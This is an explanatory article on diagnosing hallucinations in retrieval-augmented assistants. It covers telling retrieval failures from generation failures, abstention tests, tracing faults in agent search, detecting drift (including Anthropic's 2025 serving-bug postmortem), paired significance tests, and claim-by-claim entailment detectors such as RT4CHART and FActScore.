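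If a hallucination is any claim that the sources don't support, several other generation errors also count as hallucinations. A model that miscalculates a total from the figures in its context, or puts December before October, has made an unsupported claim. Adding abstention failure (6), parametric overreliance (4), misinterpretation (178), chronological inconsistency (3) and numerical error (16) to the 34 errors labelled as hallucinations gives 241, or 29% of the 832 wrong answers.

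This regrouping is approximate, and it relies on automatic labels that matched human labels only 40.3% of the time. Almost three quarters of the 241 are misinterpretations, some of which may contain no unsupported claim. In one example, the question asked what sentences two defendants had received. The answer correctly gave one defendant's sentence but then described the other's right to appeal, which the documents may well have mentioned.

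The total could also be too low, because it leaves out all 560 errors that started before generation. One question asked where a company called Retail Emporium was listed. The documents didn't contain the answer, but some irrelevant chunks mentioned New York, and the model answered "The New York Stock Exchange". The model invented this fact, but the paper uses it as an example of low precision in reranking.

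The proportion also changes with the data. Leung and colleagues ran the pipeline on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that comes with ready-made passages, and found 1,222 errors. The same regrouping gives 770 of them, or 63%. The DragonBall results support the conclusion that about two thirds of the errors in that pipeline began before the model wrote anything. They don't show that hallucination was rare, because nobody checked every wrong answer for unsupported claims.

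### Missing evidence or ignored evidence

In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that hallucination comes less from poor retrieval than from how models use what they retrieve. They split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 facets, or sub-questions that each need a single fact. Three models answered every facet in three ways: from the retrieved passages alone, from memory alone, and from both.

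A facet counted as "Evidence Failure" when the search found nothing relevant. It counted as "Evidence Overridden" when the search found relevant passages and the model failed with the passages alone, but succeeded once it could use its memory. On medical questions, 28.4% of facets were Evidence Overridden and 7.0% were Evidence Failure. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the figures were 42.3% and 5.8%.

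Much of the conflict with Leung and colleagues seems to come from the word "relevant". In the paper's worked example, one facet is the question of which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. The closest passage had a similarity score of 0.82, which the researchers treat as strong retrieval. The model declined to answer when restricted to the passages. It correctly named Billy Vessels from memory, but that answer had a support score of 0.00 against every passage. If the passages were on the right topic but didn't name the player, the model didn't override them. The search had missed the fact, so the model was right to decline.

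That example also shows that "overridden" includes correct answers. The facet percentages are shares of all facets, while Leung and colleagues' percentages are shares of wrong answers, so the two can't be compared directly.

The datasets also differ. A model has probably learned many of the facts in HotpotQA during training, but it is unlikely to know the company reports and court judgments in DragonBall. Leung and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. They found 4 cases of parametric overreliance in DragonBall and 46 in CLAPnq.

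The facet study's numbers have a further problem. All three models worked from the same facets and the same search, so the share of facets with no relevant evidence should be about the same for each. On the medical questions, the share was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama-3-8B, so the "failure" label must depend partly on how the model behaved. The study does show that models often answer from memory when given passages, but its ratios of four or seven to one are weak evidence that models ignore good evidence that often.

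### Two scores and one experiment

To avoid this confusion, a tester has to check whether the passages contain the answer, not just whether they resemble the question. Testers usually measure this with *context recall*, the share of the information needed for a correct answer that is found in the retrieved passages. If the correct answer is "30 days, counted from delivery" and the passages give the 30 days but not the starting point, context recall is one half.

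Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, combine context recall with faithfulness. Their rule for a wrong answer checks context recall first:

| Context recall | Faithfulness | Verdict | What to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Retrieval failure | Chunking, search, ranking, access filters |
| Adequate | Low | Generation failure | Model, prompt |
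| Adequate | Adequate | Undetermined: the reference answer or the judge may be wrong | A person reads the case |

They tried the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. It assigned 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and matched the planted cause 91% of the time. This is much better than Leung and colleagues' 57.8%, but synthetic cases are easier. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that in live use both scores are estimates from a judge model, so the model's mistakes affect them.

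The top row includes two kinds of failure that testers should keep separate. When context recall is low and faithfulness is high, the model stuck to the incomplete passages it was given. If faithfulness is also low, the model made something up as well. Fixing the search would correct that particular answer, but the model would invent something again the next time a passage was missing. The bottom row also includes different kinds of failure, because a faithful answer can still leave out a key detail or address a different question.

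Testers can often resolve a doubtful case by putting the correct passage into the context by hand and running the question again several times. If the answer becomes correct, the original problem was probably the search. If the model still writes "90 days", the problem is in generation. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, applied this method to a whole test set. It replaced live search results with passages already graded as relevant, so that any unfaithful answer came from the generator. The results are a best case, because live searches also return wrong or incomplete passages.

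Context recall needs a correct answer to compare against, which live traffic lacks. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes a system that works without one. For the search stage, an LLM estimates how likely it is that no chunk answers the question, that the chunks cover only part of it, or that most of them are irrelevant. A classifier then combines checks from all the stages to predict which one is faulty. The team still needs labelled examples of past faults to train the classifier.

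### Questions whose answer is not in the documents

Testers can also create a retrieval failure on purpose by asking a question that the documents can't answer. A model that is supposed to rely on the documents should abstain.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions "knowledge-gap canaries". All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three commercial systems they tested. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into each system and asked 1,000 factual questions. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of them. They asked each system those 18 questions three times, for 54 trials per system. CustomGPT.ai's system answered in 9 trials (16.7%), OpenAI's in 12 (22.2%) and Google's, running Gemini 3 Flash, in 53 (98.1%).

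Of the 53 answers from Google's system, 33 were correct, but the researchers still counted them as violations because the model must have answered from memory. This is the right rule for a RAG application. A model's training data may include public facts, but it can't include a shop's unpublished returns policy, so answering from memory there would probably produce invented answers. This is a prediction, because do Rosario and colleagues did not test private documents.

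The gap between Google's system and the other two is too large to be chance, although it applies only to the configurations tested. The gap between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful, at 3 questions out of 18 against 4. The prompts also differed. The researchers told OpenAI's and Google's systems to decline when the documents had no answer, but their own platform didn't accept that instruction, which if anything put it at a disadvantage.

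Outside the 18 questions, nearly all the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's and Google's systems had retrieved sources attached, so a citation shows only that the search returned something.

Do Rosario and colleagues found their 18 questions by accident, but a team can create more by deleting the passages that contain the answers. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this for 400 questions in each of three datasets and sorted the replies into refusals, unsupported wrong answers and "gold leaks", which are correct answers given despite the deletion. With an ordinary search, the model refused 76.7% of the time and hallucinated 12.8% of the time, leaving about 10% for leaks. With the paper's own search method, which uses explicit logical conditions, refusals rose to 82.8% and hallucinations fell to 8.3%. A leak may mean that the model answered from memory, or that a second copy of the fact was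 left in the dataset.

The refund shop could remove its returns page from a test copy of the index and ask the assistant about the jacket again. It should also ask with the page in place, because an assistant that always declines to answer would pass the first test.

Some replies look like abstentions but make unsupported claims. Leung and colleagues' pipeline was asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised in December 2018. The documents contained nothing about this, but the pipeline replied that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of abstention, replies that deny a question's premise made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions when the models could search once. A checker that treats every negative reply as a refusal would miss these replies.

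Passing the deletion test also doesn't show that a model can handle misleading passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models and found that they abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When Setiawan edited a correct passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions despite explicit instructions to abstain when unsure. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error.

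### When an agent searches more than once

All these methods are easier to apply when the application searches only once. Many newer applications are agents, in which the model generates a search query and then, based on the results, either searches again or stops. An error in the first search can change every later query, but a later search can correct it.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults at known points in an agent's run and let it continue. One question asked for the president of the country that had set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. In the original run, the agent's three searches led it to Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search. The agent then reported that the president's name was not provided.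 Only one of five methods for finding the fault picked the second search. An LLM judge that read the trace picked the third.

In the main experiment, the documents for one of an agent's searches were missing, irrelevant, false or outdated. The agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, still answered correctly more than 80% of the time. When it failed, the LLM judge identified the faulty search in 26% of cases if it was the first, 25% if it was the second and 43% if it was the third. Another method reran one search at a time with clean documents, kept the other results unchanged and checked whether the answer became correct. It identified the faulty search in 51%, 25% and 48% of cases, respectively. Random guessing among three searches would be right 33% of the time.

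These results come from only 100 failures, and the sets of questions differed between positions. Both methods also had access to the correct answer, which a team investigating live traffic would not have. The second method is weak when a bad first search led the agent to ask the wrong second question, because cleaning up the first search alone leaves the wrong second result in place.

In an agent, a hallucination can also cause a retrieval miss, the reverse of the usual order. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a "retriever error", in which sound queries return insufficient evidence, from a "search error", in which the agent's faulty reasoning spoils the query, for instance by inserting a name found in neither the question nor the evidence. A spoiled query can look well formed, so to tell the two errors apart, the tester has to check every name and date in a query against the question and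 the evidence retrieved by then.

Sometimes the search works but the agent doesn't open the right result. In an example from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque, and the search results listed three of the four web pages with the evidence. The agent opened two sections of a different page, a list of the largest mosques, and answered "Faisal Mosque". A tester who saw only the search results could conclude that the model had the evidence and misread it, so an agent's trace also has to show which pages it opened.

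## Hallucination or drift: Claude's loss of quality in August and September 2025

An assistant can work well for months and then start giving worse answers, even though its owner has changed nothing. Users of Claude, Anthropic's family of LLMs, began to complain of this in August 2025. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the models and described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

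### Three faults at once

Anthropic offers Claude through its own API (the interface that other software uses to call a model) and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It runs the models on three kinds of chip. Each fault affected only some of these routes and only some models.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
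| Servers produced stray text | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Software dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

The first fault sent requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers sent many more requests to these wrong servers. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once would probably reach it again with the next message. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The share of affected requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

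The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was the hardest to find. Before randomly picking each token, the software narrows the candidates to the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. When that happened, the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took out the workaround. That exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's effect depended on factors such as which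 operations had just run and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

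A small share of bad requests is also hard to detect by sampling. Suppose the refund shop's assistant runs on Sonnet 4 and normally hallucinates in 4% of its answers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test of 500 questions will include about four of them. Even if all four answers were hallucinated, the rate would rise only to about 4.8%. The shop would need roughly 11,000 questions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

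Users found the problem. Their complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. By 9 September the company had announced fixes for problems in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, in notices quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic added Opus 3 to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September and closed the incident five days later. Engineers never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on that model as a precaution.

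Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the routing fault occurred.

### One answer or two periods

A tester can identify a hallucination in a single answer by comparing its claims with the context in the trace. Drift is a difference between two periods, so even a thousand bad answers from one afternoon can't establish it without a baseline, which is a measurement made the same way in an earlier period.

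Anthropic did not report whether Claude hallucinated more during those weeks. A stray Thai word is not a claim, so it isn't a hallucination, but the dropped tokens could well have caused hallucinations. If "30" is by far the most likely token after "You can return it within" and the software drops it, the assistant may write "90" instead. That answer would be a hallucination, and drift would explain why such answers were more common than in July.

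Drift can also leave the hallucination rate alone, or even lower it, as some possible changes at the refund shop show:

| What changes | What customers see | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's software drops likely tokens | "90 days" instead of "30 days" | Rises |
| The shop cuts its limit and updates the page | "14 days" instead of "30 days" | Unchanged |
| A server fault adds stray characters | Garbled answers | Unchanged |
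| A new instruction asks for shorter answers | The number of days without the conditions | May fall, because short answers make fewer claims |

### A similar incident in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributed the problems this time to the product built around the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more.

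The API was unaffected, so a team calling the same models directly would have seen no change. If a Claude Code user had recorded only the model's name, that record would not have helped them find the cause, because the name stayed the same.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed these problems. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length instruction. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

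At least one user, Stella Laurenzo, had a baseline. She analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms match closely. She could make the comparison afterwards because the sessions had been saved, which is a good argument for keeping traces before anything seems wrong.

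Providers' status pages are a poor substitute. When OpenAI first posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) in October, it gave no cause, and customers could not tell from the notice whether answers had become worse or just slower.

### What to hold fixed

Suppose the refund shop measures a hallucination rate of 4% in September and 7% in November. Before blaming the model, it has to rule out several other changes:

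| What may have changed | How it could raise the rate | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model or a default setting | Request a dated version and set every option explicitly |
| Prompt | Somebody adds an instruction | Keep every version of the prompt |
| Documents | A new page pushes the right one out of the search results | Save a copy of the whole index |
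| Question mix | Customers ask harder questions | Use the same questions both times |
| Detector | Somebody updates the judge model or its prompt | Score both sets of answers with the same detector |

A change in the mix of questions alone could explain the shop's figures. For example, the assistant might hallucinate on 2% of questions about delivery and 10% of questions about refunds. If 25% of questions are about refunds and the rest are about delivery, the overall rate is 4%. If the share about refunds rises to 62.5%, the overall rate rises to 7%, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind of question.

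The detector is the easiest thing to check, because the shop can run today's detector over the answers it stored in September. If it now marks 7% of those as hallucinated, the detector has changed and the assistant may not have. The shop can then run September's questions with September's prompt and documents on the current model. If the rate goes back to 4%, the cause is in the questions, prompt or documents, and the shop can bring in November's versions one at a time to look for it. Single changes may not be enough to reveal the cause, because changes can interact. The length instruction in Claude Code, for example, reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

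If the rate stays at 7%, the model or the provider's servers are the likely cause. Using a dated model version rules out an announced update but not a server fault like those of August 2025. A tester can look for such a fault by sending the same questions through a second platform. The stray characters, for example, never appeared on Amazon's or Google's service.

### Five hundred prime numbers

Holding the questions fixed doesn't help if they are badly chosen. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and of the older GPT-3.5. On 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023) reported the GPT-4 result in *Fortune* under a headline about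 a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem".

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers from the same range, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the models could not use shortcuts such as the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. For 19997, the March version listed the possible divisors and then stated without checking them that none worked.

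A model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" both score 50% on a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, but on a set of only primes, the first scores 100% and the second scores 0%. Since these questions came without sources, a wrong "no" stated as fact is a hallucination, and a tester using the original set would have reported a rise in the hallucination rate from about 2% to about 98%. On a balanced set, the same tester would have found almost no change.

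In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a given one. They found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had declined, but they agreed that its behaviour had changed. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply on the prime numbers fell from 821 characters to 4. On 50 programming problems, the share of replies that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The study did not check whether the code inside the marks was correct. An application that ran the replies directly would still have broken, so the drift was real, even though "GPT-4 got worse" was not a fair summary.

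In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor described the general problem as whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artefact of the prompt. The choice of questions can also create an artefact. If the correct answer to every question in the refund shop's test is "Yes, you can return it", an update that makes the assistant agree with everyone will look like an improvement. The test also needs questions where the answer is no and questions that the documents don't answer, and the shop should report a separate rate for each kind.

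### Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday

Answers can differ between two days without any drift because of the random draw. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

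If a model answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, the cause could be random sampling, a web page that somebody corrected overnight, or a change at the provider. A tester who asks only once a day can't tell which. Suppose the tester asks 20 times each day. If 6 answers are wrong on Sunday and 5 on Monday, random sampling can explain the difference. If all 20 are wrong on Sunday and none on Monday, something has changed. Keeping daily records for weeks also helps, because random errors are scattered over time, while drift usually starts around a particular date.

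Google DeepMind measured this inconsistency on a larger scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in groups of four similar tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the related prompts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

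These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a refund assistant that only reads text would never face them. The stricter score also combines variation between runs with variation between similar prompts.

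Even so, in a test of several hundred questions, some that passed last month will fail this month although nothing has changed. The shop can see how many by running the same version twice and counting the answers that switch between pass and fail.

### Is a rise from 4% to 7% real?

With 500 questions in each period, the shop's 4% and 7% correspond to 20 and 35 hallucinated answers. The usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. The combined rate is 55 in 1,000, or 0.055, so:

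z = (0.07 − 0.04) ÷ √(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.03 ÷ 0.0144 ≈ 2.1

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. With 200 questions in each period, the same two rates give a z of only 1.3. Chance would produce a difference that large about 19% of the time, so the shop could not tell drift from chance.

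This test treats all the answers as independent. That is reasonable for two separate samples of live traffic, as long as each customer appears only once. With sticky routing, one customer can contribute several bad answers, so it is safer to sample one answer per conversation. The test is a poor fit when the shop asks the same 500 questions twice, because harder questions tend to fail both times. The formula treats these differences in difficulty as noise, although they affect both periods equally.

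A paired test, such as McNemar's, compares each question with itself. The same totals might break down like this:

| | November: hallucinated | November: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **September: hallucinated** | 15 | 5 |
| **September: sound** | 20 | 460 |

The test leaves out the 475 questions with the same result both times because they give no information about a change. Of the other 25, 20 got worse and 5 got better. If nothing had changed, each would be equally likely to go either way. Here z is the difference divided by the square root of the sum, (20 − 5) ÷ √25, which is 3.0. The evidence is much stronger than before, although the two rates are the same.

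Pairing helps more when more of the same questions fail both times. If only 2 questions had failed both times, 33 would have got worse and 18 better, and z would be 2.1 again. A small test can still be inconclusive even with pairing. With 200 questions, 6 failed both times, 8 got worse and 2 got better. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

If the shop runs each of its 500 questions ten times, the 5,000 answers are not independent. It should work out each question's hallucination rate in each period, subtract one from the other, and test whether the average of the 500 differences is zero. A shop that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even without drift, so it makes sense to repeat the test before acting on an alarm. The hallucination rates in both periods also include the detector's mistakes, which need a separate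 correction.

Individual results can change even when the total is stable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's score on 467 visual puzzles rose by about two percentage points between March and June 2023, yet the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. The paired table shows such cases. In the shop's example, the 20 questions whose answers got worse are the ones to investigate first, by comparing each question's November trace with its September trace.

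## Checking an answer claim by claim against its sources

Deciding whether November's answers contain more hallucinations than September's requires comparing each claim with the passages in the trace. Several detectors automate this by splitting an answer into claims, checking each claim against the context and combining the results. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a detailed version for RAG applications. Its detector labels every claim and points to the sentences in the context that support or contradict it.

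### What "retromorphic" means

The researchers describe their method as retromorphic testing. Yu, Mang and colleagues had proposed this technique in *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) to get around the test oracle problem, which arises when testers don't know a program's correct output. Testers can instead run a second program that reverses the first and compare the result with the original input. To test a sine function, for example, a tester takes an angle between −90° and 90°, computes its sine, feeds the result to an arcsine function and checks that the same angle comes back. If it doesn't, one of the two programs has a bug.

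In RT4CHART, the RAG application is the forward program and the detector is the backward one. The analogy is loose, because an arcsine recovers the whole input to a sine, while the detector can't rebuild a returns page from one sentence about refunds. It only checks that each claim can be traced to something in the context. As with sine and arcsine, though, when the check fails, the fault may lie in the answer or in the checker, which is also an LLM.

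### From answer to verdict

Most claim-level detectors follow some version of these steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** An LLM does this sentence by sentence, and has to keep negations, quantities and dates as well as hedges. RT4CHART withholds the context at this stage so that it can't influence the wording of the claims.
2. **Restore references.** "It lasts 14 days" becomes "The free trial lasts 14 days", so that the claim makes sense alone.
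3. **Find the relevant passage.** Some detectors search for the closest passage. RT4CHART divides the context into overlapping chunks, normally of 25 sentences with 10 shared between neighbours, and tries every chunk.
4. **Test entailment.** One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. An LLM or a smaller classifier decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
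5. **Combine the verdicts** into one for the whole answer.

RT4CHART tests each claim for entailment twice. In the first round, a claim counts as contradicted if any chunk of the context contradicts it. Otherwise it counts as entailed if any chunk entails it, and as unmentioned ("baseless" in the paper) if none does. In the second round, the judge model receives the claim with the whole context and assigns the final label. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim in the first round, the prompt points to that chunk as a hint.

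The paper's example is a question about the rules for a free trial. The context has four sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension, (2) only new users who verify their identity are eligible, (3) the trial lasts 14 days, and (4) eligible users can request one extension of seven days. To keep the example small, each chunk has two sentences.

| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | First round | Final label |
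|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unmentioned | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unmentioned | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Unmentioned | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Entailed |
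| The trial includes priority email support | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned |

The claim about the extension depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4. No single chunk contains all three, so only the second round can confirm the claim. RT4CHART fails an answer if one claim fails, so the whole answer counts as contradicted.

### How well RT4CHART works

The researchers used two corrected versions of RAGTruth, a public set of RAG answers with hallucinated passages marked by hand. The original annotators had missed many of these passages. When others re-annotated 408 of the answers to make RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then built RAGTruth-Enhance, which has 2,675 answers. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 answers where an LLM's judgment differed from the original label.

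The RT4CHART paper compares its detector with four existing ones. Vectara's commercial product gives the whole answer one score, and LettuceDetect is a trained model that marks suspicious words. SelfCheckGPT and MetaQA generate additional answers or reworded versions to compare with the original. The comparison also includes a single prompt asking GPT-4o mini, the model behind RT4CHART, to mark hallucinations directly.

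| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall / F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |
| Single prompt | 0.861 / 0.630 / 0.727 | Not reported |
| Vectara | 1.000 / 0.269 / 0.424 | 0.894 / 0.608 / 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 / 0.233 / 0.371 | 0.907 / 0.545 / 0.681 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 / 0.216 / 0.352 | 0.853 / 0.102 / 0.182 |
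| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 / 0.143 / 0.244 | 1.000 / 0.167 / 0.286 |

The paper reports an 83% improvement in F1 over the best existing detector on RAGTruth++, but this exaggerates the benefit of splitting answers into claims. That detector, Vectara, raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers, so its threshold was probably too cautious for this data. The single prompt reached an F1 of 0.727, so the extra steps added only about 0.05. Even a poor detector can also have a high F1 when hallucinations are common. The paper's counts imply that roughly 60% of the answers in RAGTruth-Enhance are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.75, higher than any of the four existing detectors.

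Claim splitting helps much more with finding the error inside the answer. On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART's F1 for overlap between the text it marked and the text that people marked was 0.404, against 0.081 for the single prompt. RT4CHART's score is still low, partly because it often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. But knowing which sentence contains the error would still help an engineer repair the answer.

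RT4CHART costs about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. With a stronger model, GLM-4.7, recall on RAGTruth-Enhance rose to 0.992 but precision fell to 0.663, so about a third of the flagged answers were sound. Upgrading the judge model is therefore likely to change the false alarm rate.

### From FActScore to small entailment models

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this kind of checking popular. They asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people, split the text into "atomic facts" and paid people to check each fact against Wikipedia. The score for one answer is:

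score = number of supported facts ÷ number of facts

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts per answer, excluding abstentions. ChatGPT scored 58%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. The second assumption fails for a refund assistant, where a wrong deadline matters more than a wrong colour. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. The researchers automated the checking with an LLM, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) later provided an open-source version.

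*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to RAG by checking claims against the retrieved passages. With one prompt, an LLM splits the answer into statements. With a second prompt that includes the passages, it gives a short explanation and a yes or no on whether they support each statement. The faithfulness score is again the share of statements that are supported.

On 50 questions about Wikipedia pages, Ragas matched people's choice between two answers 95% of the time, compared with 72% when an LLM rated each answer from 0 to 10. The test was probably easy, because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with access to the page and the other without it. The test also doesn't show what score an answer needs to be safe. The method is still used, for example in *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the R programming language.

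Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, so researchers trained small ones for the job. *MiniCheck* (2024) presented a 770-million-parameter model that matched GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. To create training examples, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together, then a document containing both. Removing one sentence of the pair produced a document that no longer supported the fact. On about 3,000 claims from biographies, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured an F1 of 0.827 for MiniCheck and 0.840 for GPT-4o.

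In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models now hold the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against documents. Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, which makes a checker that combines three models. The checker scored 79.5% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, which is level with the best single model. Two of its three models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones.

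### Four supported claims out of five

Suppose the refund assistant writes: "You can return the jacket within 30 days of delivery. We will refund the full price to your original card and send you a free return label." This answer contains five claims: the limit is 30 days, it runs from delivery, the refund covers the full price, the money goes to the original card, and the label is free. The context supports the first four and doesn't mention labels.

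The average is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, so the answer would pass in a team that accepts 0.8 or more, but it fails under RT4CHART's strict rule. The average can also hide the false claim. If the assistant added five true statements about the shop, the score would rise to 0.9, but the customer would still expect a free label.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a rule between the two. Its detector, HallDetect, scores each claim as the highest probability that any chunk entails it minus the highest probability that any chunk contradicts it. HallDetect then takes the geometric mean of the claim scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. If any score is zero or below, it flags the answer immediately.

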